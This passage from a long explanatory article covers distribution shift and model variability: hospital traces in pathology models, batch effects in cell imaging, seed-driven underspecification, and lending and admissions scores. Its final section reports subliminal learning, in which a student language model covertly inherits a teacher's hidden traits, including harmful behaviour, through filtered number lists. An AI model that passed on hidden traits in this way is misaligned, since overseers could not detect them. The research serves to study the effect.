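This version ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose 30 neighbours match in both biology and centre, 5 only in biology and 10 only in centre. The old index is 35/40, or 0.88, which looks nearly balanced. The new index is 5/15, or 0.33, which shows more clearly that neighbours matching in only one respect more often match in centre. Values from the two versions are not comparable.

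Kömen, de Jong and colleagues on the PathoROB team tested 20 foundation models on patches from 34 medical centres and could identify the centre from the features with 88% to 98% accuracy. All 20 had robustness deficits, though models generally did better if they were trained on more varied data or had learned from text reports as well as images. The team published these results in June 2026, and this account follows a summary by BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where part of the team works.

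### Do the errors follow the hospital?

A model may encode the hospital without using it for a diagnosis. To check for such use, de Jong and colleagues examined the mistakes of a classifier that gives each patch the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours. Its mistakes come from neighbours with the wrong type. For breast and colon cancer, which all five centres supplied, about a fifth of these neighbours should come from the patch's own centre if centres play no role. Among the closest such neighbours in Phikon-v2's features, more than 95% did. The other models showed the same tendency, some much more weakly. Logistic regression can in principle learn to ignore irrelevant features, but it was also wrong more often on patches that the first classifier got wrong because of the centre.

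How much harm this does depends on the training data. Kömen, Marienwald and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* that traces of the site can lower accuracy when the classes are unevenly spread across sites, as in the North and South example. They chose small datasets with known, stark differences between sites and did not test on new ones. BIFOLD describes a case from the PathoROB study in which a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital the model associated with healthy tissue.

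Ordinary accuracy does little to reveal this. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, compared 20 models on Camelyon, a set of lymph node slides from breast cancer patients at Dutch hospitals. They criticise the robustness index for leaving out many patches. Here, more than half had neither a patch of the same tissue type from another centre nor one of the other type from their own centre among the 11 neighbours that the index considered. The paper's own measure searches further out and compares a patch's distances to the nearest patches of each kind. The last column of the table shows cases where the patches of the other type from the same centre are at least as close.

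| Model | Tumour or normal, accuracy | Centre, accuracy | Robustness index (0 to 1) | Patches where the centre dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.81 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.66 | 22.5% |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | 0.11 | 65.1% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 0.02 | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | 0.01 | 99.3% |
| DINOv2-B, trained on ordinary photographs | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.56 | 34.5% |

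CONCH and Hibou-L recognise tumours equally well, but the centre dominates over biology for less than a quarter of CONCH's patches and for almost all of Hibou-L's. Models that did better on this measure tended to lose less accuracy when Grisi and colleagues gave simple classifiers a shortcut to exploit. Camelyon is a hard case. On two other sets of slides, biology dominated for the typical patch in at least 19 of the 20 models, although the centre still dominated for some patches in every model.

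### What shared equipment achieves

Three of the five hospitals that supplied the Camelyon slides used the same model of slide scanner, and the other two each used a different one. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, plotted Phikon-v2's features in two dimensions. Patches from the three hospitals with the same scanner formed one cloud, while patches from each of the other two formed a separate cloud. The scanner is therefore probably a large part of what distinguishes these hospitals, and using the same one made their images much more alike. Some differences remained, since Grisi and colleagues could still identify the hospital almost perfectly from the full set of Phikon-v2's features.

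Even slides from a single hospital differ. In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) used nine prostate biopsies from nine patients at one Dutch hospital. From the features of seven foundation models, they could tell which slide a patch came from 81% to 90% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Classifiers that graded the tissue were 72% to 80% accurate if they had trained on other patches from the same slide, but 47% to 60% accurate on a new slide. That drop probably reflects differences between patients as well as between slides. It cannot reflect differences between hospitals, because all the slides came from one. Nine slides are too few to estimate how large the drop would be elsewhere.

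HistoEncoder's features identified the slide most reliably, yet it was also the most accurate model on new slides. It was trained only on prostate tissue, so its features may capture more information of every kind, including which slide an image came from. Reliable slide identification is therefore a reason to test a model on new slides, but not a substitute for doing so.

Training can make a model less sensitive to the differences between hospitals that remain after equipment and procedures are standardised. Filiot and colleagues, who work for the company Waiv, retrained ten foundation models for this purpose. The average robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and Phikon-v2's rose from 0.47 to 0.81. Phikon-v2's features then grouped the Camelyon patches by tumour and normal tissue instead of by hospital, although the retraining had used no slides from those hospitals. Accuracy on other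 tasks did not suffer, and the average score on 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6. The method did not work equally well in every case, and the original Phikon still had an index of only 0.24 on Camelyon after retraining.

Another approach uses matched images of the same tissue, made with different stains or scanners, so that a model can learn which differences to ignore. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) recommends using such images as a practical way to improve models after their initial training.

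Models appear more robust in controlled experiments with staining and scanning than in the hospital comparisons. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven AI models on soft tissue tumours, which are rare and varied. Several foundation models performed well despite changes of stain and scanner, particularly when the training data included a few slides with different staining. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) tested twelve foundation models on eleven realistic kinds of image change and found them consistently more robust than older networks. Mid-sized models did at least as well as the largest.

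A laboratory that wants to standardise its staining also needs to know how much variation a model can tolerate. Most evaluations compare whole hospitals, so they can't attribute a drop in accuracy to any one property of the stain. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* (Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues, 2026) uses measured staining conditions as references and alters the images to match them. The tissue stays the same, so any change in the model's answers comes from the simulated stain.

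## One cell experiment repeated across batches and laboratories

Slides and scans from two hospitals differ partly because the patients differ. A laboratory that grows cells can largely rule out this cause by repeating the same treatment on the same kind of cell. Few datasets are collected under tighter control, yet models trained on some repeats of such an experiment perform clearly worse on a new repeat.

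The experiments use plastic plates with hundreds of small wells, each holding its own population of cells. Researchers add a treatment to each well, such as a chemical compound or a short piece of RNA that reduces the activity of one gene. They then stain the cells with fluorescent dyes, and an automated microscope photographs every well. Cell Painting, the most common version, uses six dyes to show eight parts of the cell, including the nucleus and the mitochondria. A treatment can change how many cells there are, how they look and how they spread out, though often too subtly for anyone to see. Drug developers use these images to find compounds that affect cells in the same way as a known drug.

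A batch is a group of plates that a laboratory processes together. A batch effect is a measurable difference between repeats of one experiment that comes from how people carried it out rather than what they were studying. *Evaluating batch correction methods for image-based cell profiling* (Arevalo, Su and colleagues, 2024) lists several causes that occur even within one laboratory, including small changes in the microscope's lamp, the strength of the stain and the growth of the cells.

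### The same design 51 times

*RXRX1* (Sypetkowski, Rezanejad and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset that the drug-discovery company Recursion built to study batch effects. Recursion ran one experimental design 51 times, at least a week apart. Each run used four 384-well plates, but only the 308 inner wells of each, because conditions vary more at the edge. The treatments were 1,138 short RNAs, all at the same concentration. Of these, 1,108 had one well per run, and the other 30 were on every plate as positive controls. Each plate also had one untreated well. The team randomised the positions for every run, so a model could not learn to recognise a treatment by its place on the plate.

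With two photographs per well, this makes 51 × 4 × 308 × 2 = 125,664 images, or 125,510 after quality checks. The laboratory, design and staining protocol stayed the same, but the cell type varied. Of the 51 runs, 24 used cells from the umbilical vein, 11 used retinal cells, 11 used liver cells and five used U2OS, a line of bone tumour cells.

A network has to identify the treatment in each image. Sypetkowski and colleagues split the data in two ways, one with training and test images from the same batches and one with test images from batches not used in training. They also checked how well a simple classifier could identify the batch from the network's internal features. Random guessing would be right about 2% of the time.

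| Method | Treatment, shared batches | Treatment, unseen batches | Batch named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 91.1% | 75.1% | 59.2% |
| Gradient reversal | 89.1% | 71.2% | 1.8% |
| AdaBN | 91.1% | 87.1% | 16.4% |
| Both | 90.2% | 86.2% | 2.3% |

The standard network's accuracy fell by 16 points on new batches. Gradient reversal, which penalises a network for using features that reveal the batch, made the training batches indistinguishable but lowered accuracy on new ones. As with the hospital scans, a model was not necessarily better when a classifier could not identify the source of its data.

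AdaBN recovered 12 of the 16 points. Networks of this kind rescale their internal signals using averages from the training data, while AdaBN uses averages from the image's own batch. It therefore needs a set of images from the new batch, but no labels. It suits RxRx1 particularly well because every batch contains the same treatments, so a difference in averages between two batches of the same cell type is probably technical.

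Training on more repeats of the experiment also improved accuracy. On new batches of umbilical vein cells, the standard network was 39.5% accurate after training on three batches of those cells and 84.2% accurate after training on all 33 training batches. The larger training set also contained far more images, so the gain did not come only from the variety of batches.

### Telling a batch effect from harder images

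A lower score on new batches could just mean that their images are harder. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) controlled for this in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets for testing models on data from new sources. They trained a network on 33 RxRx1 batches and tested it on 14 others. They then replaced 14 of the training batches with one photograph per well from the test batches, keeping the amount of training data the same, and tested on the other photograph of each well.

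| Training batches | Test batches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | The same 33 | 35.9% |
| 33 | 14 others | 29.9% |
| 19 of the 33, plus the 14 others | The 14 others | 39.8% |

The last two rows use the same 14 batches, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the 9.9-point gap. The gap between the first two rows is only 6.0 points because the unseen batches were slightly easier, with fewer U2OS cells, on which models do worst.

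Both datasets probably overstate the effect of the batch alone. Most treatments have only one well per run, so a network trained on the same treatment in the same run has usually trained on another photograph of the well it is tested on. The two photographs share the well's position and cell density as well as its batch. The 30 positive controls have four wells per run and would allow a fairer comparison.

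Accuracy is much lower in WILDS mainly because Koh and colleagues reduced the computation needed by using smaller images, three of the six colour channels, half the training photographs and a lighter network. *MorphoHELM* (Hayir, Crawford and Lu, 2026) attributes the fall from over 80% to around 40% to holding out batches, but Sypetkowski and colleagues also held out batches and still reached 75.1%.

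In a 2019 competition on the same data, the best entrants achieved almost perfect accuracy on unseen batches. They combined both photographs of each well, used stronger networks and used the labelled control wells in the test batches. They also exploited the experiment's design, in which each treatment occurs once per run and always shares a plate with the same 276 others. Exploiting this design would not help with images from any other experiment, but the result shows that the batch effect had not destroyed the signal.

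### Twelve laboratories and one set of compounds

RxRx1 comes from a single, carefully run laboratory. The Joint Undertaking for Morphological Profiling (JUMP) had twelve laboratories produce images and deliberately let their equipment differ so that others could learn to correct for the differences. *JUMP Cell Painting chemical dataset* (Chandrasekaran, Seal and colleagues, 2023) covers 115,796 compounds. The partners exchanged compounds and tested each about five times, at three to five sites.

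The shared protocol standardised most of the biological conditions. *Unleashing the potential of cell painting assays* (2024) reports that the laboratories all used U2OS cells and exposed them to the compounds for 48 hours. The dose was 10 micromolar everywhere except at one partner, which used 0.625 micromolar. *Advancing morphological profiling with self-supervised learning through comparative insights into representation learning* reports that the stains and magnification were also the same, but that the laboratories used five microscope systems and their images varied in size. Some plates had 384 wells and others had 1,536.

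To make the sites comparable, each laboratory also tested the same 301 compounds, which were likely to have visible effects. Eight compounds with especially distinct effects served as positive controls on most plates. Researchers can take any well with one of these eight compounds and look for the most similar well in another batch or laboratory. If the images are consistent, that well should contain the same compound.

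*Integrating chemical structures as treatments improves representations of microscopy images* (Yu, 2025) did this for the eight controls. CellProfiler is standard software that measures hand-designed features such as the size, shape and texture of cells. Yu fine-tuned the vision model DINOv3 on cell images. MICON, Yu's own model, learns to give similar descriptions to images of the same compound from different batches and laboratories. The last two columns are for wells from a laboratory whose images the models had not trained on.

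| Method | Known laboratory, match in another batch | Known laboratory, match in another laboratory | New laboratory, match in another batch | New laboratory, match in another laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CellProfiler | 36.6% | 9.3% | 39.3% | 7.3% |
| DINOv3 | 42.4% | 19.2% | 33.5% | 11.0% |
| MICON | 62.2% | 28.4% | 51.6% | 11.3% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Without correction, CellProfiler's measurements were useless for matching even these eight compounds between laboratories. MICON did better between laboratories included in its training data, but most of that improvement disappeared when it was tested on a new laboratory. With all 301 compounds, where random guessing would be right 0.33% of the time, MICON found the right match 11.9% of the time in another batch and 3.9% in another laboratory.

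The laboratories' images have more in common than these raw scores suggest. After Hayir and colleagues normalised the measurements on every plate, even the weakest methods matched the 301 compounds about ten times as often as guessing would. Accuracy was still lower when matching to other laboratories than to other batches, and it fell further when the matching well had to be in a different position on its plate.

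That last result shows a drawback of standardisation. If every laboratory puts a compound in the same well, its images may look alike partly because of the well's position, for instance near an edge. A shared layout can therefore make laboratories appear to agree more than they do. RxRx1 prevents this by randomising the positions.

Arevalo and colleagues found that, before correction, wells from three laboratories still grouped by laboratory even though all three used the same model of microscope. When they compared five laboratories with three types of microscope, the batch effects were harder to remove, but the measures of biological signal changed little.

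Finding different compounds that act on cells in the same way is harder than matching repeats of one compound. Hayir and colleagues tested whether each compound's closest matches included significantly more compounds that act the same way than chance would produce. Between laboratories, fewer than 5% of compounds passed with any method, and the researchers expected 5% to pass by chance. But they counted a compound with several batches as passing only if more than half of its batches passed, which would happen by chance less than 5% of the time. The methods therefore did very poorly, though perhaps not quite as badly as guessing.

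### Correcting a plate from its control wells

Every JUMP plate has control wells that contain no test compound, only DMSO, the solvent in which the compounds are dissolved. Since these cells should be the same everywhere, differences between them show how the plates differ technically. Arevalo and colleagues use them as follows, for each plate and each measured feature:

1. Take the feature's values in the control wells and find their median, $m$.
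2. Find how far each control well lies from $m$, ignoring the direction, and take the median of these distances, $d$.
3. Convert the value $x$ of every well on the plate, treated or not, into

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - m}{d}.$$

Suppose two laboratories measure the brightness of the nucleus after the same treatment, and the second has a brighter lamp. The numbers are invented.

| Laboratory | Control wells | $m$ | $d$ | Treated well | After correction |
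|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96, 98, 100, 102, 104 | 100 | 2 | 110 | 5 |
| B | 190, 195, 200, 205, 210 | 200 | 5 | 225 | 5 |

The two treated wells have different raw values, 110 and 225, but both lie five typical deviations above their controls. Medians keep one spoiled control well from distorting the result. The method assumes that the lamp affects treated and control wells alike, and it can't correct differences between positions on the same plate.

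Sypetkowski and colleagues rescaled the brightness of the RxRx1 images before training, using averages from different sets of wells. Accuracy on unseen batches was 60.8% with one average for the whole dataset, 68.4% with averages from each batch's control wells, and 73.4% with averages from each plate's control wells. Averages from all the wells on each plate also gave 73.4%, so the control wells were enough. Plate averages worked better than batch averages, which shows that plates differ within a batch. Rescaling each image by its own average worked best, at 75.1%.

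Correcting one feature at a time misses differences that affect many features together. A method called sphering uses the control wells to find these. If $\mu$ is the average of the control wells across all features and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together, each well becomes

$$z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(x - \mu).$$

This shrinks whatever varies most among the control wells and enlarges what hardly varies. Any variation among these wells counts as technical noise because they all received the same control treatment.

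### Ten methods compared

Arevalo and colleagues used JUMP data to test ten correction methods, most of them developed for measurements of gene activity. Within one laboratory, normalising each plate against its controls removed most of the batch effects, and no method improved much on that. Between laboratories, sphering and ComBat, which is also used on hospital scans, did little better than this normalisation and sometimes worse.

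Harmony and a version of Seurat were among the best three methods in all five of the study's scenarios. Seurat finds pairs of wells in different batches that are each other's closest match, and treats the difference between them as the batch effect. Harmony groups similar wells from many batches and shifts each batch towards the others within its group. In the hardest scenario, with 82,412 compounds and several types of microscope, no method removed the batch effects adequately. Ravi, Vadvalkar and colleagues have since reported a faster method that performs about as well as the best earlier ones (*Scalable Batch Correction for Cell Painting via Batch-Dependent Kernels and Adaptive Sampling*, 2026). In their largest test, data corrected with this method scored over 30% better than uncorrected data.

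Such scores are hard to interpret, because a method could mix the batches perfectly by making every well look the same. Arevalo and colleagues therefore based 40% of the total score on removing batch effects and 60% on preserving biology. Hayir and colleagues re-examined one of the ten methods, scVI, which had scored 0.33 against 0.29 for the uncorrected baseline. When they shuffled the compound labels to remove any biology the score could detect, scVI still led by between 0.02 and 0.03. Some lead was expected, because mixing batches raises the score whatever the labels are. But with the true labels, scVI scored only 0.31 for biology, compared with 0.30 for the baseline, so almost none of its advantage came from recognising compounds better. *Progress and new challenges in image-based profiling* (2026) notes that researchers still don't agree on which measures to use.

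### Removing biology with the batch effect

Batch effects often act through the biology of the cells. Koh and colleagues give the example of a more concentrated growth medium, which makes cells multiply faster. Switching on genes for cell growth does the same, so a correction that removes all variation in growth will remove the difference between batches but also hide the effect of those genes.

Sphering shows how this can happen. Suppose that among control wells, growth has a standard deviation of 4 units and cell shape has a standard deviation of 1 unit, and the two vary independently. Sphering divides changes in growth by 4 and leaves changes in shape as they are. A drug that slows growth by 6 units then has a sphered effect of 1.5, which is smaller than the effect of a drug that alters shape by 2 units.

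The evidence on whether sphering helps is mixed. Yu found that it substantially improved every method tested, but applied plate normalisation in the same step, so the gain may have come from either. Hayir and colleagues tested the steps separately. Scaling and reducing the number of features generally helped. Sphering made results worse in most cases, especially when they matched individual wells, though it sometimes helped when they averaged several wells per compound. They suspect that sphering removes biological signal that is entangled with the batch.

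Gradient reversal may have had the same fault in RxRx1, since it lowered the network's accuracy by two points even on batches the network had trained on. AdaBN did not lower accuracy on those batches, but it benefited from a design in which every batch contained every treatment. If all the growth-slowing drugs had been in one batch, AdaBN could have removed much of their effect, just as ComBat can remove much of the effect of an illness when all the ill patients come from one hospital.

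## Different models from the same training recipe

In the labelling experiment with tweets, models trained on labels collected on different screens were almost equally accurate but flagged different posts. Models can diverge like this even when the screen, the laboratory and the equipment stay the same, because chance affects both which outcomes end up in a training set and the training itself. When another AI model writes the training data, the data can also carry traits of that model that the usual filters miss.

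### One borrower and two datasets

A lender wants to know how likely each applicant is to fall behind on a loan, but its records only show which past borrowers did. In *Observational Multiplicity*, George, Needell and Ustun (2025) treat such records as a single random draw. If the same people could live through the same years again, some who fell behind would pay on time, and training on the new records would produce a different model. They use "observational multiplicity" to mean the range of models that chance in data collection could have produced.

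Suppose that an applicant called Maria resembles 50 past borrowers in everything the lender records, and that the true risk for such people is 10%. The lender's model uses the share of those 50 who fell behind, and the lender refuses anyone with an estimated risk above 12%. Here are two datasets that the same 50 borrowers could have produced:

| | Fell behind | Maria's estimated risk | Decision |
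|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset | 4 of 50 | 8% | Approved |
| Second dataset | 7 of 50 | 14% | Refused |

Neither dataset contains a mistake. In about 23% of possible datasets, seven or more of the 50 would fall behind, and Maria would be refused even though her true risk is below the limit.

George and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call regret, which is the variance of a person's predicted probability across the outcomes that chance could have produced. In a group of $n$ identical people with true risk $p$, it is

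$$\text{regret} = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

For Maria this gives $0.1 \times 0.9 / 50 = 0.0018$. The standard deviation is the square root of this, or 4.2 percentage points. With 5,000 similar borrowers instead of 50, it would be only 0.4 points. Predictions are therefore most arbitrary for people whose outcomes are hard to predict and for people with few others like them in the data.

Nobody can measure regret directly, because a lender can't give the same people the same loans again. George and colleagues estimate it by simulation:

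1. Train a model on the real data and note its predicted probability for each person.
2. Draw a new outcome for each person at random, using those probabilities.
3. Train a new model on the new outcomes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and calculate how much each person's prediction varies.

The method depends on the first model being roughly right. A lender with the first dataset above would start from 8% and estimate a standard deviation of 3.8 points for Maria. With the second dataset, the estimate would be 4.9. Both are close to the true value of 4.2. But if nobody in a group had fallen behind, the model's estimate of their risk would be zero, every simulated outcome would be the same, and the estimated regret would be zero. In a group of five people who each have a 10% risk, there is a 59% chance that nobody falls behind.

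George and colleagues checked the method on three datasets with real characteristics but simulated outcomes, so they knew the true regret. The estimates were mostly reasonable, but in the largest dataset the method usually underestimated regret for the people with the highest regret. The unusual cases in that dataset belonged to groups of 14 to 80 people with a rare characteristic, out of about 41,000 people.

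They also applied the method to 13 million home loans from Fannie Mae, a large American mortgage company. For 98% of the loans, the estimated regret was below 0.0001, equivalent to a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. The highest value was 0.022, a standard deviation of about 15 points. Most borrowers would therefore get nearly the same prediction from another draw, but the remaining 2% amounts to at least roughly 200,000 loans. Borrowers who had fallen behind were more likely to have high regret.

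These figures probably understate how much predictions would change if a second team followed the same recipe to collect a new dataset. The simulation redraws only the outcomes for the same borrowers, but a second team would also get different borrowers.

Estimated regret can still be useful. In the three test datasets, models were typically more accurate for people with low regret, so a developer could withhold predictions for the others. In two of the three datasets, collecting extra outcomes first for high-regret cases improved the model faster than collecting them at random.

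### Whether admissions officers followed the score

A different prediction matters only if it changes what someone does. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested whether it did at a highly selective American university whose admissions officers saw a computer-generated score for each applicant.

The team trained two models to predict who would be admitted, one on applications from the previous year and the other on applications from the previous two years. Both used the same method and the same information about applicants. Their AUCs were 0.87 and 0.88 on held-back applications from the previous year's regular admissions round, and 0.81 and 0.82 on early applications from the year of the experiment. Yet the two models gave different scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants in the experiment. For each applicant,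 the team chose at random which model's score the admissions officers would see.

Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, about 4.4% got in when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference is 0.42 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 1.1, so it could easily be due to chance. The effect did not grow steadily with the gap between the scores, and there was no clear effect among applicants who had a 9 or 10 from at least one model.

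Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions were largely unaffected by which model they saw. Their data rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point. But only about 4% of applicants get in, so a one-point increase would raise an applicant's chances by a quarter, and a moderate effect remains possible.

The experiment also can't show whether the officers ignored the scores or used them but disregarded small differences. Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that the scores mattered. But the models were built to predict admission, so the same pattern would appear even if nobody had looked at the scores. Some of the models' disagreement may also come from real differences between the two years of applications rather than chance.

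The officers were experienced, read essays and recommendation letters, and used the score only as a rough guide to which files deserved attention. Other professionals may rely more on scores. Lee and colleagues cite a study of sentencing in Virginia in which higher risk scores led to longer sentences. When a lender refuses applicants automatically, no officer can overrule the model.

### Equal test scores from different random seeds

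Training the same kind of network twice on the same data also produces two different models. A network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, usually start at random values, and training goes through the examples in random order. The computer generates these random choices from a number called the random seed, which developers usually pick without much thought.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied what this choice can change. A training task is underspecified if the training data and test score are compatible with many models that behave differently elsewhere. One of their examples is an epidemic. In a standard model of how a disease spreads, early infections grow at the rate

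$$\beta - \frac{1}{D},$$

where $\beta$ is the rate at which an infected person infects others and $D$ is the average number of days for which a person is infectious. Different pairs of values can give the same rate, as in this invented example:

| $\beta$ | $D$ | Early growth rate per day | Infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 days | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 30% of the population |
| 0.7 | 2 days | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 | 4.5% of the population |

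Both versions fit the early case numbers equally well, so testing them on held-out early days would not help to choose between them. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model, the forecast depended on the value of $D$ at which the search started. A neural network has millions of weights, and its training data usually leave far more of them undetermined.

In an underspecified task, several solutions score equally well, and which one a developer gets depends on chance. The hospital shortcuts described earlier are a different problem, because they raise the test score and so push every training run towards the same fault.

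D'Amour and colleagues trained many copies of a model with different seeds, confirmed that their ordinary test scores were nearly equal, and then gave them stress tests, which check behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't cover. For ImageNet, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 and fine-tuned (further trained) 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million other images. Some stress tests used artificially damaged versions of the ImageNet test images, and another used ObjectNet, a set of new photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

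| Test | ResNet-50, average accuracy | ResNet-50, standard deviation | BiT, average accuracy | BiT, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated images | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

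Two copies of ResNet-50 trained from different random seeds, with almost the same scores on ordinary images, typically differed by two or three points on pixelated ones, and their ordinary scores barely predicted which would do better. But the seed explains little of the overall loss, because pixelation lowered the average copy's score by 56 points and no seed came close to avoiding that drop.

The copies differed more in their individual answers than in their accuracy. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary test images and 51% of the ObjectNet images. Two copies of BiT, the stronger model, were more consistent but still disagreed on 6% and 25% of these images, respectively.

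Language models showed larger differences in behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT from scratch with five seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times, producing 100 models per task. One task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and every model's accuracy was between 96.0% and 96.5%. The stress test measured whether a model was more likely to link "she" to a profession if more women work in it. The correlation between the models' choices and American employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. In a second task, judging how similar two sentences are, the correlation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. A model's accuracy was only weakly related to how much it relied on such stereotypes, so avoiding them need not make a model less accurate.

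The team also tested models that predict kidney injury from the hospital records of about 700,000 American patients. Doctors order blood tests at certain times of day and in certain combinations, and a model can learn these habits along with signs of disease. The researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant. Two models that differed only in their random seeds then changed their decisions to different extents, and mostly for different patients. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time of day scored just as well on the ordinary test, which suggests that developers can prevent some unwanted behaviour without losing accuracy.

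The results for medical images were less clear. Ten models for detecting eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the ordinary test, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Ten models that classify skin conditions varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall, but chance could readily explain the variation in all but one of the four types tested.

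### Later results for speech and language models

The same pattern has since appeared in a model that transcribes speech. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words, for six training seeds. On LibriSpeech recordings held back from training, the best and worst seeds differed by 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a different collection, they differed by 8.57 points. With a much larger model and three seeds, the differences were 0.06 and 2.66 points. The contrast between the two collections is much sharper than the contrast in most of the 2020 image tests.

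Seeds can also make it hard to tell whether a change to the training data has helped. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a language model with 35 billion weights to reason in Greek. Accuracy varied more between three runs that differed only in their seeds than it did with any change the researchers made to the data or training method. The researchers estimate that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs of each version, and that confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. All three models still reasoned entirely in Greek and at similar length.

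Overall scores are often similar across seeds too. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared fifty training runs of small language models, ten at each of five sizes, and found that training mostly went the same way whatever the seed, apart from some outlier runs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of a model with 3 billion weights.

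Such results are consistent with D'Amour and colleagues, who also found stable averages on ordinary tests. Models with similar averages can still disagree on individual cases. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates this with two models that are each 60% accurate but give the same answer only 20% of the time. That is the lowest agreement possible at this accuracy, and most real pairs will agree far more often. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found somewhat more variation between seeds in models' reasoning biases than in their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Averaging over several seeds measured the biases more reliably.

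The random seed may affect larger models less. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models trained with different seeds in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. Early in training, the models' predictions became more alike and then diverged. Later, the larger models' predictions slowly became more alike again, but the smaller models' did not. Predictions differed more for rare words and content words, such as nouns, than for common grammatical words.

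### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Developers often train one language model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that the student can pick up traits of the teacher that the text never mentions, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeat the central experiment and describe how it works.

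The researchers give the teacher a hidden instruction to love a certain animal, such as owls, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. The researchers keep 10,000 of 30,000 answers and fine-tune a student on them. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher but never sees the hidden instruction. Finally, the researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal.

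A control student trains in the same way on numbers from a teacher without the instruction, to show whether training on numbers alone changes the answers. In the original experiment, for most animals, students whose teachers loved a different animal hardly ever named the one in question. The trait therefore depends on which teacher wrote the numbers, even though the requests and the filter were the same. Cloud and colleagues also reported the effect for harmful behaviour, and for training data made of code or written reasoning.

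Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B, where it was stronger for some politicians than for animals. After training on numbers from a teacher that had been told to love Donald Trump, the student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. But when teachers were told to love elephants, dogs or tigers, students trained on their numbers became less likely to name those animals. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also found very little change in two Llama 3 models.

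### Whether teacher and student must share a base model

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started from different random weights, and gave a theoretical reason why a shared start should matter. A simplified version goes as follows. Let $\Delta$ be the change in weights that gives the teacher its trait, and let $J$ record how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the change is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the base model's by about $J\Delta$, even on requests for numbers. A small training step towards those outputs changes the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step. Comparing its direction with $\Delta$ gives

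$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \geq 0.$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the change that produced the trait. If the student starts from other weights, its $J$ is different and this is no longer guaranteed. The argument suggests why the effect is possible but doesn't predict its strength, partly because real students learn from sampled numbers instead of the teacher's exact outputs.

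Other researchers accepted that transfer depends on the teacher and student models having the same starting weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that without them, the student's internal structures would not match the teacher's and it could not decode the numbers. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) paired teachers and students from the same base model in most experiments because transfer had been reliable only between such pairs.

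Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since shown that a shared base model isn't strictly necessary. They used small models from the Pythia and OLMo families and varied what the teacher and student had in common. They counted a run as successful if the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did.

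| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
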